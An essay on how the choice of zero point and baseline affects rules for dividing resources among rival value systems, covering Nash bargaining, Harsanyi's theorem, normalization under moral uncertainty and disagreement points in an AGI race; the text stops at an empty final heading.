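# Choosing the zero point and baseline outcome when rival value systems divide resources

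## What a zero point is and when it changes shares

A zero point is the outcome assigned zero on a scale of value. A baseline is the outcome from which a party measures its gains and losses. Both matter when parties who want different things divide resources, because many division rules use each party's gain over a baseline. If the baseline changes, the same rule can give the same parties very different shares.

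The parties are value systems, meaning consistent ways of ranking outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, that a person, a group or a moral theory might hold. The resources they divide can be as small as a charity's budget or as large as all the matter and energy that a civilization starting on Earth could ever reach. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) gave economists the standard version of the question: which bargain should two rational people expect when several would help them both? Philosophers borrowed it for moral uncertainty, which arises when someone gives some credence to several moral theories and still has to act. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as the bargainers. Writers on the long-term future face the same question at the largest scale. For example, John (2025), in *Deep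 Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, favours a future with artificial general intelligence in which everyone has a say and everyone's moral theory has a seat in a "moral parliament".

### A unit and a zero

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents a value system's ranking of gambles. Suppose someone ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and finds Y exactly as good as a coin toss between X and Z. Then Y must be halfway between X and Z on any scale that represents this person's ranking. Enough comparisons of this kind fix the relative spacing of all the outcomes, but not the zero point or the size of the unit. Nash notes that if u is a utility function, so is au + b for any positive a, where a sets the unit and b sets the zero point.

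Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the size of a degree and the location of zero, and neither is more correct. Changing the scale preserves ratios of differences but not ratios of levels. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the step from 20 °C to 25 °C, which stays true in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9). But 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, since the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F.

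A normalization fixes the unit of each utility function, for instance by giving all of them the same range or variance, so that one party's loss can be compared with another's gain. Equal ranges or variances do not constrain b, so two value systems can share a unit without sharing a zero. A party's weight is separate from both its unit and its zero. It is the multiplier or exponent that a rule gives the party because of, say, its share of the population or the credence that someone places in a theory.

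### Three meanings of "zero"

People use the word "zero" for three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The most harmless kind of zero point is the arbitrary origin of a utility function, the b in au + b. The essay *Choosing the Zero Point* illustrates it with two utilitarians, Ursula and Vader. Vader's utility for every outcome is Ursula's plus one. Adding one to every option doesn't change the ranking, so the two always make the same choice when they face the same options.

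The essay is about which outcome a person judges neutral. Most people sort outcomes into good and bad, with a neutral point close to the world they deal with every day, so learning of vast suffering nearby makes them feel that everything is now deep in the negative. The essay advises moving the neutral point to the world as it has turned out to be, for the sake of peace of mind. This would not change a perfect utilitarian's choices. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also uses the idea of neutrality, describing human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI (systems whose goals are not the ones people wanted) as roughly "zero-value" futures. Unlike the choice of an origin, that is a claim someone could dispute. Judging that an outcome has zero value also makes it meaningful to say "this future would be a tenth as good as that one", which has no meaning on a scale with an arbitrary origin.

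Another possible zero point is the outcome if talks fail. Nash finds it natural to assign zero to the prospect of no cooperation between the bargainers, which leaves only the units free. Nobody has to regard this outcome as neutral. It could be a war that both sides dread or a status quo that suits one of them very well. In a real negotiation it has to be predicted, which is sometimes difficult. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics derive it from how the direct conflict after a breakdown would end. Under moral uncertainty there is no breakdown to predict, because the theories one person is weighing do not actually negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept this and treat the choice as open. They suggest the combination of each theory's lowest available utility, a lottery in which each theory determines the choice with a probability equal to the person's credence in it, or some outcome fixed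 from outside, such as "doing nothing".

A single value system can easily have three different zeros: the outcome it considers neutral, the outcome if talks fail, and the outcome assigned zero on its utility scale. For a view that values flourishing lives, these might be an empty universe, a ruinous war over the galaxies, and a third outcome chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

### Which rules depend on the zero

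Option P gives each of two parties a utility of 4, while option Q gives the first party 2 and the second 7. Q has the higher sum of utilities, 9 to 8, but P has the higher product, 16 to 14.

Adding 10 to each of the first party's utilities raises the sums to 19 for Q and 18 for P, so Q still leads by one. The products become 84 for Q (12 × 7) and 56 for P (14 × 4), so Q now has the higher product as well. The ranking by product changes because a product depends on proportions. Moving from P to Q originally halved the first party's utility, but now reduces it by about 14 percent. The second party's utility rises by 75 percent in both cases.

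The choice of zero point generally doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks options, because adding a constant to one party's utilities changes every option's total by the same amount. Such a constant appears in the best-known theorem about weighted sums. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered individuals and a society who all rank gambles in the standard way, and assumed that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. As Coulhon and Mongin (1989) restate his result, society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones plus a constant b. Although the weights matter a great deal, b doesn't affect any choice.

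A sum does need a fixed unit. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that players could manipulate a plain sum by transforming the utility functions they declare. For example, someone who multiplies all their numbers by a thousand gets their way. This is why people who favour sums are interested in normalization.

Unlike the sum, the product depends on where each party's zero is and not on the scale of its utilities. Multiplying one party's utilities by a thousand multiplies every product by a thousand, so the same option still has the largest product. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, places the sum and the product in one family of rules, which add up some power of each party's utility, or its logarithm. Adding logarithms ranks options exactly as multiplying utilities does. His derivation of the family requires positive utilities, and in most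 of his examples zero stands for the lowest feasible level. Shifting one party's zero can change the answer under every rule in the family except the plain sum.

| Rule | Change one party's unit | Move one party's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of utilities | Result can change | No effect |
| Product of gains over the baseline | No effect | Result can change |
| Sum of square roots of gains | Result can change | Result can change |

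"Moving the baseline" in the last column means choosing a different outcome as the baseline, not assigning new numbers to the same outcome. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, criticize a standard framework in their field for failing to separate a real change in people's well-being from a change in the measurement scale, and the same distinction matters here. If the rule multiplies gains over the baseline, adding 10 to a party's whole scale also adds 10 to its utility at the baseline, so its gains stay the same. Adding 10 in the example above changed the winner only because the baseline stayed at the number zero, which after the shift stood for an outcome ten units worse for the first party. Bargaining theorists can therefore agree that no utility function has a privileged zero and still disagree about which outcome should be the baseline.

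### The Nash solution

In Kibris (2008), a bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible payoff profiles and a disagreement point d. A payoff profile gives one utility for each party, and it is feasible if some agreement could produce it. The disagreement point is the profile that results if the parties fail to agree. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible profiles from which one party can gain only if another loses. A bargaining rule picks one profile for each problem.

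The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains over d. Nash derived this product from conditions on the solution: no other feasible outcome is better for both parties, the two gain equally when their positions are symmetrical, and the solution stays the same when options the parties would not have chosen are removed. We can set both disagreement utilities to zero and choose the units so that the outcome with the largest product has utilities (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with one edge along the line where utilities add up to 2. If everything in that square were available, the first two conditions would leave only (1, 1). By the third condition, (1, 1) is still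 the solution when the options that are not actually available are removed. The proof doesn't require comparing one party's units with the other's, but it requires d from the first step.

With unequal parties, each gain carries an exponent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use this asymmetric Nash solution, with the credence in each theory as its exponent, and so maximize

(u_A − d_A)^w_A × (u_B − d_B)^w_B

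for two parties A and B with weights w_A and w_B that add up to 1. They note a convenient property of exponents: splitting one theory into two identical copies, and its credence along with it, makes no difference to the result.

### Two views and one unit of resources

Suppose views A and B divide one unit of resources. Each values only its own use of resources, and values it linearly. If A receives x and B receives the rest, their utilities are x and 1 − x. Every split that uses the whole unit lies on the Pareto frontier, because one view can gain only what the other loses. Moulin observes the same of any division of a single good that everyone wants more of. Efficiency therefore doesn't favor any of these splits over another.

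A weighted sum doesn't help much either. It equals w_A·x + w_B·(1 − x), which is a straight line in x, so all the resources go to the view with the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, all splits tie. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this point about a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals: if value is linear in spending, maximizing a weighted sum never singles out a divided budget as best.

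The Nash solution does divide the unit. Taking logarithms, the task is to maximize

w_A·log(x − d_A) + w_B·log(1 − x − d_B).

At the maximum, a little more for A must add as much to the first term as it takes from the second, so w_A/(x − d_A) = w_B/(1 − x − d_B). Solving for x gives A's share:

**x = d_A + w_A(1 − d_A − d_B)**

The bracket is the surplus, the part of the unit that remains after each view has received the equivalent of its baseline. Each view gets that equivalent plus a fraction of the surplus equal to its weight. With equal weights, A's share is 1/2 + (d_A − d_B)/2, which depends only on the difference between the two baselines.

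With d = (0, 0), the surplus is the whole unit and the split is 50/50. With d = (0.6, 0.1), the surplus is 0.3, each view receives half of that on top of its baseline, and the split is 75/25. The resources, the weights and what each view values are the same in both cases. The shares differ because the outcome without agreement is now better for A than for B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the general point that a party with little to gain from agreement has the stronger bargaining position.

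A baseline of 0.6 means that the baseline outcome is as good for A as having 60 percent of the resources to itself. The formula does not take into account the reason for this, which might be that A would win a fight over the resources or that A happens to like the way things are going.

The baseline matters most to parties with little weight. A's share can be rearranged as w_B·d_A + w_A(1 − d_B), so raising A's baseline by 0.1 raises its share by 0.1 times B's weight. That is an increase of 0.05 if the weights are equal and 0.09 if A's weight is 0.1.

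Choosing another rule from Moulin's family would not avoid this. With equal weights and a common unit, every rule in the family except the plain sum gives the same formula for A and B, because each ranks equal gains highest when the total is fixed. In this example, the choice of d matters more than the choice among those rules.

### Corners and kinks

The formula holds as long as it gives a number between 0 and 1, which it always does if neither baseline is negative and the two add up to less than 1. If the baselines add up to more than 1, no split gives each view at least its baseline, so no agreement is possible.

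One view takes everything, a corner solution, when the baseline is much worse for the other view than having no resources, for example because a breakdown would bring a war that it abhors. A takes the whole unit when d_B ≤ −(w_B/w_A)(1 − d_A). With equal weights, this means that A's baseline exceeds B's by at least 1. If d = (0, −1.5), the formula gives A 1.25, which is more than the one unit available, so the solution is the nearest feasible split, with everything for A. B gets nothing but still gains 1.5 over its baseline, which is more than A's gain of 1.

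A large weight does not guarantee a large share. If A has a weight of 0.99, B has a weight of 0.01, and d = (−100, 0), the formula gives A a share of −0.01, so B takes the whole unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this result and discuss it under the heading of fanaticism, the worry that a theory somebody barely believes might dictate what they do. They leave open whether real cases meet the condition, because that depends on how one picks the disagreement point.

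A and B's frontier is a straight line, so the solution moves whenever d does. On a frontier with a sharp bend, the solution can stay where it is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two theories. With equal weights and a baseline of (0, 0), the compromise in the middle wins. If the first theory's baseline rises, the compromise still wins until that baseline passes 0.4. In the straight-line case, the same rise would have moved A's share from 50 to 70 percent. The compromise keeps winning because moving away from it takes 0.7 from the second theory for every 0.3 that the first one gains.

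The outcome of Nash's own example also stays the same when the zero point changes, though he does not remark on it. Bill and Jack barter nine small items, from a whip to a pen, which they value differently. If we measure gains from what each owns at the start, the product of their gains is largest when Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. If we measure from owning nothing, the largest product gives the same final allocation. The choice of baseline affects shares most when the parties want the same thing and can get it only from each other.

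### The candidate baselines

Five answers to the question of where to put the zero recur in the literature. For A and B they come to the following:

- **No baseline.** A weighted sum with normalized units decides, and the view with the larger weight takes everything.
- **The outcome without agreement.** The numbers in d come from a forecast of what would happen otherwise, and could be (0.6, 0.1) or almost anything else.
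- **The empty universe.** Nobody uses any resources, so d = (0, 0).
- **The worst outcome.** Each view starts from its own lowest available utility. For A and B that is (0, 0) again, but it differs from the empty universe for a view like C.
- **Each party's own share.** Each view receives a fixed share and uses it alone. If the shares equal the weights, d = (w_A, w_B), and A and B have no surplus left to divide.

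## The view that no zero point is needed

A rule that adds up utilities needs no zero point. It sets a unit for each value system, multiplies each system's utilities by its weight, and chooses the outcome with the largest total. Moving one value system's zero never changes which outcome has the largest total. Defenders of this view also argue that anyone who wants to rank gambles consistently has to add utilities.

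### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists call these utility functions von Neumann-Morgenstern functions, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived them from rankings of gambles in 1944. Such rankings fix the relative spacing of outcomes but not the zero point.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state Harsanyi's theorem with stronger assumptions than the version in the previous section. Suppose that every individual ranks gambles in the standard way, and society does too. Society prefers one gamble to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Suppose also that for each individual there is some pair of gambles that only this individual distinguishes. Then society's utility for a gamble p must be

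v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

with positive weights. As before, the constant c doesn't affect any choice.

A small example shows why a product fails these conditions. Option X gives two parties utilities of (1, 0), Y gives them (0, 1), and Z gives them (0.5, 0.5). A coin toss between X and Y has an expected utility of 0.5 for each party, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z, and a sum also ranks the two equally. But the product is 0 for X, 0 for Y and 0.25 for Z. Someone who ranks options by the product, and ranks gambles in the standard way, must rank the toss as low as X and Y. They would then prefer Z to the toss, even though both parties are indifferent. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, make the general point that no social ranking that obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms yields the Nash solution as its favourite outcome.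 If that consistency matters more than anything the product offers, we should reject the product, and then we no longer need a zero point.

The economist Amartya Sen, and later Weymark, raised a well-known objection to reading the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism. Other numbers, such as the cubes of the original utilities, represent the same rankings equally well, but a weighted sum of those numbers doesn't represent society's ranking. Karni and Weymark accept that only a moral judgment can make von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities the right measure of gains and losses, and they make that judgment. The objection concerns which numbers should be added and gives no reason to look for a zero point.

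The bigger gap is that Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying one party's utilities by a thousand and dividing its weight by a thousand leaves the weighted sum unchanged. We therefore need a unit of utility for each party before we can say that their weights are equal.

### A unit from the range

Relative utilitarianism, a common proposal, rescales each party's utilities so that the worst outcome under consideration for that party gets 0 and the best gets 1. It does this by subtracting the utility of the party's worst outcome from each of its utilities, then dividing by the difference between its best and worst. It then adds up the rescaled utilities for each outcome and selects the outcome with the highest total.

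Peitler and Schlag apply it to a monopolist who sells to students and adults. If the firm may charge the two groups different prices, students get a consumer surplus (what they would have paid minus what they do pay) of $10,000 and adults get $61,250. With a single price, students get $2,500 and adults $80,000. The single price has the higher total in dollars, $82,500 against $71,250. If the firm charged only its cost, which is zero, students would get $40,000 and adults $245,000, the most each group could get. On scales from 0 to 1, where 1 is each group's maximum, separate prices give each group 0.25, while the single price gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices have the higher total on these scales.

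Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown that no reasonable method can combine individual rankings into a social one if society's choice between two options must ignore how people rank them against anything else. Dhillon and Mertens dropped the part of this requirement that makes society ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another, on the grounds that we can only learn the strength of a preference by comparing the two options with others. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y. Under x the four get 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, and the fifth child dies of an illness that y would have cured. The children's rankings of x and y don't show how much more is at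 stake for the fifth child. Adding outcomes in which one of the other children dies shows how little the extra toy matters by comparison.

Although relative utilitarianism sets the worst outcome to zero, that zero has no influence on the choice. For a party with weight w,

w(u − min)/(max − min) = w·u/(max − min) − w·min/(max − min),

and the last term is the same for every outcome. We could skip the subtraction and simply divide by the range. Karni and Weymark note that Karni did this in an earlier paper and in effect got the same rule. The worst outcome matters only because it is one end of the range.

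### A unit from the variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue against giving every theory the same range. They imagine Sophie, who has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1 percent in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad for the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are for utilitarianism, so Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001 percent. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts almost every option at one of the two ends of its scale.

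Variance normalization takes all the options into account. It divides each theory's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so that every theory has the same variance. Suppose there are 100 options. One theory puts 50 of them at 0 and 50 at 1, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Another puts one option at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.07. After the division, the distance from the lowest utility to the highest is 2 for the first theory and about 14 for the second, whereas range normalization would make the two distances equal.

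Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want theories with equal credence to have an "equal say", which they define in two ways. The first is to measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest theory on which all options are equally good, since a theory of that kind has no influence on a decision. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, theories have an equal say when their standard deviations are equal. With other measures of distance, the range or the average distance from the median must be equal instead. The second definition is based on voting power. A tiny increase in someone's credence in a theory should improve their decisions, by that theory's standards, by the same amount whichever theory it is. Only variance normalization meets this condition.

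The mean plays the same limited role here as the minimum did earlier. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that shifting every theory's mean to zero may be convenient but makes no difference, because we only compare options with one another. For example, the completely indifferent theory could assign 0 to every option or 17 to every option, with the same result.

People who decline to choose a zero still have to choose a set of outcomes over which to calculate the range or variance, and they disagree about how. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that using only the options in the current decision can lead to recommending A over B, B over C, and C over A in three separate choices. They prefer to use all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each seemed before the person learned anything about the world, though they admit that this is much harder in practice. Stuart Armstrong,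 who worked with them on the problem, objects in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the variance changes when someone lists the same option twice, whereas the range doesn't.

### The baseline returns through the unit

According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, relative utilitarianism assigns a utility of one to a "good" option and zero to a "bad" option. These are generally the best and worst options, but the "bad" option could also be the outcome without agreement. That would be a natural choice for people who care about what an agreement adds.

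The two views from the previous section, A and B, divide one unit of resources and value it linearly. With equal weights and a range from 0 to 1 for both, all splits tie. Now suppose the baseline is d = (0.6, 0.1), and we rescale each view's utilities so that its baseline is 0 and its best outcome, having the whole unit, is 1. A's baseline is 0.4 below its best outcome, so we multiply its utilities by 2.5. B's is 0.9 below, so we multiply by 1.11. Each bit of resources now adds more than twice as much to the total if it goes to A rather than B, so A gets everything. A would still get everything with a weight of 0.31.

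Here we added utilities rather than multiplying gains. The zero points still cancel, but the baseline determined the outcome because it fixed the units. As with the Nash solution, a better baseline helps the party that has it.

Armstrong describes the general pattern in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*. Most normalizations ask how much utility a party would pay to get from some reference outcome to full control over the decision. They differ in the reference outcome, which can be control by the party's worst enemy, a random choice or the default. For A and B with equal weights, the results are as follows:

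| Reference outcome | A's utilities multiplied by | B's utilities multiplied by | Who gets the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst split for each view | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| The average split, 0.5 for each | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| The default, (0.6, 0.1) | 2.5 | 1.11 | A |
| The worst outcome, if a war worth −1 to A and 0 to B is possible | 0.5 | 1 | B |

The last row is ordinary relative utilitarianism with the war added to the list of outcomes. Nobody would choose the war, but including it doubles A's range and so halves the weight given to A's share of the resources. Karni and Weymark concede that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others in this way, and call this arguably unsatisfactory. Armstrong worries that basing the unit on the worst outcome invites extortion.

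Defenders can reply that they don't have to measure from the default. They can also dispute what counts as the "best" outcome. If A's best outcome is the most it can have while B still gets the equivalent of its baseline, A's distance is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. B's distance is 0.4 − 0.1, also 0.3, so the two are tied again. Variance normalization avoids the problem more thoroughly because it has no single reference outcome, and Armstrong finds that it doesn't fit his pattern. But the likelihood of each option still affects the variance, so if we used up-to-date credences, a forecast of what will happen could influence the units. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the credences a person starts with, so the units don't change as the person learns more.

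The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of gains, also maximizes a sum with the right weights, but we need the baseline to find those weights. *FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on recommending food to households, proves that an outcome is the Nash solution if it maximizes a weighted sum and all the weighted gains there are equal. For A and B with d = (0.6, 0.1), every split that uses the whole unit maximizes the plain sum, but the gains are equal only at 75/25, the Nash split.

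I think the final step, addition, therefore needs no zero point. The same is true of the whole procedure only if the units are set without a baseline.

### All or nothing

Maximizing a weighted sum can also fail to divide resources between the views. When both value resources linearly, the view with the larger weight gets everything, and normalization can't prevent this because it only rescales the weights. Armstrong notes that the best policy can jump from one side to the other as credence passes one half. With weights of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, A gets the whole reachable universe, but it gets nothing if two percentage points move to B.

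Defenders can attribute the all-or-nothing result to linear utilities. If each view's utility is instead the square root of its resources, maximizing the weighted sum gives A a share of w_A²/(w_A² + w_B²), which is 52 percent for a weight of 0.51 and 69 percent for a weight of 0.6. Weighted sums therefore divide resources well enough when returns diminish. This reply helps less with views that count each additional flourishing life as much as the last, since doubling the resources could double the value at any scale. For those views, a defender has to accept the all-or-nothing result or, if the weights are exactly equal, choose among tied splits on other grounds.

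Maximizing a weighted sum also doesn't guarantee that each party gains by taking part. With a baseline of d = (0.6, 0.1) and equal units, a slightly larger weight for B gives B everything. A's utility falls from 0.6 to 0, so A will walk away if it can. The Nash solution rules this out because it is limited to outcomes that leave each party at or above its baseline.

One reply is that the parties often can't walk away. Moral theories in one person's head have no outside option, and a planner who wants the best overall result isn't seeking the parties' agreement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a related objection to their own principle of equal say, which is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If so, it isn't unfair to give a theory nothing.

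Another reply is that the winners could compensate the losers. In the pricing example, students lose $7,500 and adults gain $18,750 from the move to a single price, so any payment from adults to students between those amounts would leave both groups better off. Peitler and Schlag point out that such payments usually don't happen. Working out the payment also requires a baseline, in this case the outcome with separate prices.

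A defender could also say that a party shouldn't expect to gain from every decision, because over many decisions it may suit every party to lose where it has little at stake and win where it has a lot. I find this convincing for a person making thousands of choices, but much less so for a single division of nearly everything, where no later decisions can make up for a loss.

### Do people prefer sums or products?

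In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals would shorten waiting times, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or lower the cost of a visit. In the main set of scenarios, every improvement was 1, 51 or 101 units. The proposal with the largest sum differed from the one with the largest product in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, and the researchers tested 18 of these.

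In one scenario, the proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit for the three groups by (51, 1, 1), (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51) dollars. The second proposal has the highest sum (203, against 153 for the third), but the third has the highest product (132,651, against 10,201 for the second).

Each of four conditions had 102 participants and yielded 216 responses to scenarios where the rules disagreed. Without charts, 116 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum, while guessing would have given about 72 for each. With charts, including one designed to make the sum easy to see, between 145 and 165 matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. The version without charts was probably too hard, since only 56 of 132 responses matched the rules when both favoured the same proposal. Participants also preferred the product's proposals to those of a sum with a penalty for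 inequality or a rule that maximizes the smallest gain.

Moore and colleagues set the zero point in their design by measuring each improvement from no change, and they kept all utilities at 1 or more because the product gives odd results below that. Suppose that every group had already received a discount of $50, and we counted the total discount instead of the new one. The proposals would become (101, 51, 51), (51, 151, 151) and (101, 101, 101), and the second would have the largest product as well as the largest sum. So the participants favoured a product of gains measured from the status quo, in scenarios where nobody could lose. The experiment didn't test whether they would favour a product measured from a different zero point.

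A defender of sums can explain the result without products. Perhaps participants thought that saving $101 is less than twice as good as saving $51. If the value of a saving is its square root, the equal proposal has the higher total, 21.4 to 21.1. Moore and colleagues themselves note that maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms. Also, the question was about the best compromise, which is not necessarily the best outcome.

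## The outcome without agreement, from the status quo to an AI-shaped future

If a rule leaves every party better off than it would be without agreement, each party has a reason to take part, whatever it thinks of the others' values. A weighted sum does not guarantee this.

### The reason to join

Nash wanted to work out how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of two people. This is the difference between having the opportunity and not having it, so the baseline is what each person can expect if the two don't cooperate. Anyone who gains over that baseline does better by signing than by refusing, even if they don't care about the other party or agree with them about what is fair.

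Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the condition that both parties gain can replace Nash's condition that no other feasible outcome is better for both. Suppose A and B can reach any gains that add up to 1 or less, and some rule gives them only (0.4, 0.4), which wastes 0.2. If every possible gain shrinks to 80 percent of its size, the smaller set still contains (0.4, 0.4) and adds no new options, so the rule should still give (0.4, 0.4). But shrinking all the gains is equivalent to changing the units, so the rule should also give 80 percent of its earlier answer, (0.32, 0.32), and it can't give both. As long as both parties gain, any waste leads to a contradiction of this kind, so the parties must end up on the Pareto frontier.

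A party that gains by signing an agreement might later gain even more by leaving it. Nash's barterers, Bill and Jack, avoid this problem because they can swap a book for a pen on the spot, but an agreement about distant galaxies would take effect over millions of years. A baseline that is good on the day of signing secures compliance only if someone can enforce the agreement or if leaving never becomes attractive.

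In Nash's simple case, the outcome without agreement is easy to describe. He assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, so if talks fail, both keep what they have. Rival value systems in one universe can affect each other without consent, so someone has to predict what the others will do next to work out what each would get without an agreement.

### Three readings of the status quo

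Bargaining theorists often call the disagreement point the "status quo", which can be confused with the present state of affairs. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) take the status quo in wage negotiations during a strike to be what the two sides receive while the strike lasts. That could be far less than they received before the strike.

For rival value systems, "what happens without agreement" could mean that the world stays exactly as it is now. It could also mean that existing laws, trade and trends continue. Or it could mean the expected result of a contest in which each party tries to impose its values on everyone.

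If the baseline is the status quo continuing unchanged, it is worth almost nothing under a value system concerned with cosmic scale. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, at about 200 trillion, and humanity uses only one of them. If A and B value stars linearly, both have a baseline of practically zero, and with equal weights they split the resources 50/50.

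The same baseline has very different implications for people who care about life on Earth. Suppose they assign 0 to the destruction of life on Earth, 0.9 to the present, and 1 to a safe and thriving Earth. They need only one planet, so they hardly compete with A for resources, and their baseline barely affects how the stars are divided. But it does affect which risks they should accept. If the baseline is the present, frozen as it is, they should refuse any plan with more than a 10 percent chance of destroying life on Earth, even if the plan would otherwise make Earth perfect. Now suppose the present course has a 30 percent chance of destroying life on Earth and otherwise leaves things as they are. If that course is the baseline, it is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and they should accept the same kind of plan with a risk of up to 37 percent.

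The participation argument supports using the present state of the world as the baseline only if somebody can keep the world in that state. Otherwise, a party that refuses to sign gets whatever happens next, so it should compare the agreement with that.

*Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) centers on the difference between the present division and the one expected from a contest. In its model, two states each receive a flow of benefits from the present division of territory while they negotiate a new one. Either can go to war at any point, at a cost, and the winner takes everything. Powell found that war is least likely when the division the states expect from fighting is close to the present one. Suppose the present division is 50/50, but A would win a war with a probability of 0.8. If the present division is the zero point, the Nash split is also 50/50, and A would rather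 fight than accept it unless war costs A more than 0.3 of the total value.

*A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) lets the final allocation depend on both the status quo and the threat point. Because it uses two reference points, it arrives at a class of solutions rather than a single formula.

### Walking out and breaking down

How the contest would begin also matters. Binmore and colleagues consider two players who take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. Their talks can fail because one player leaves for the best opportunity elsewhere, an outside event ends the talks, or the players disagree forever. In the model, the baseline is what the players get while they keep disagreeing, allowing for the risk that an outside event ends the talks. The value of leaving affects the division only if it is more than the player would get by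 staying to bargain. In that case, the player gets exactly that value and the other player gets the rest.

Suppose A and B are equally patient and neither gets anything while they are deadlocked. If A could get 0.4 by walking out and B could get 0.1, the split is still 50/50, because B knows that A would not give up half for 0.4. If A could get 0.6 instead, the split is 60/40. The Nash solution with (0.6, 0.1) as its baseline would give A 75 percent.

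A war that A would have to start is like walking out, so it only sets a minimum for A's payoff. A race to build powerful AI that is already under way, and that someone might win while the others are still talking, is more like the outside event, so its expected result belongs in d. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied both impatience and the risk of a breakdown as reasons to settle, and found that in either case the result approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small.

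### Fighting or compromising

In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on the whole reachable future. The ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals drastically, even if most habitats disappear. If each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and the odds are even, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

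Both sides can do better by agreeing. The ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore eliminate 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik estimates that each side would value this deal at about 60, 10 more than it expects from the race.

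A side that wins with probability p won't accept less than 100p, so the odds of winning set the baseline. On Tomasik's illustrative frontier, the ecologists get 100 − x²/100 when the welfarists get x. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. With even odds, it gives them about 61 and 63. In the 80–20 case, the welfarists gain 14 over their baseline and the ecologists gain only 8, but the welfarists still get little more than half of what they would get with even odds.

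The gains in this example exist because the two sides don't want exactly the same things. A and B, by contrast, compete for exactly the same resources and value them linearly. If one or the other is sure to win everything and the contest uses up no resources, their baselines are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1, so there is no surplus to share. Tomasik makes the same observation about an agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the first, it values a sure two-thirds share exactly as much as a two-thirds chance of everything.

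A surplus can come from differences in what the parties need. In Tomasik's example, a paperclip maker wants planets with iron and carbon, while those who want to create happy minds want stars for energy, so the two can trade. A surplus can also come from risk aversion. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself has almost no chance of winning a race for the universe, but granting her wish would take almost no resources, so an agreement could make it nearly certain that she gets what she wants.

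Some parties would rather gamble for all the resources than divide them. Tomasik imagines a view on which the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half of all matter would be worth a quarter of the maximum, while a 50 percent chance of getting all matter has an expected value of half the maximum. A party with this view would reject an equal split, but Nash counts a lottery as a possible agreement, so the parties could draw lots with the same odds as a fight and avoid the losses from fighting.

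### A default shaped by AI

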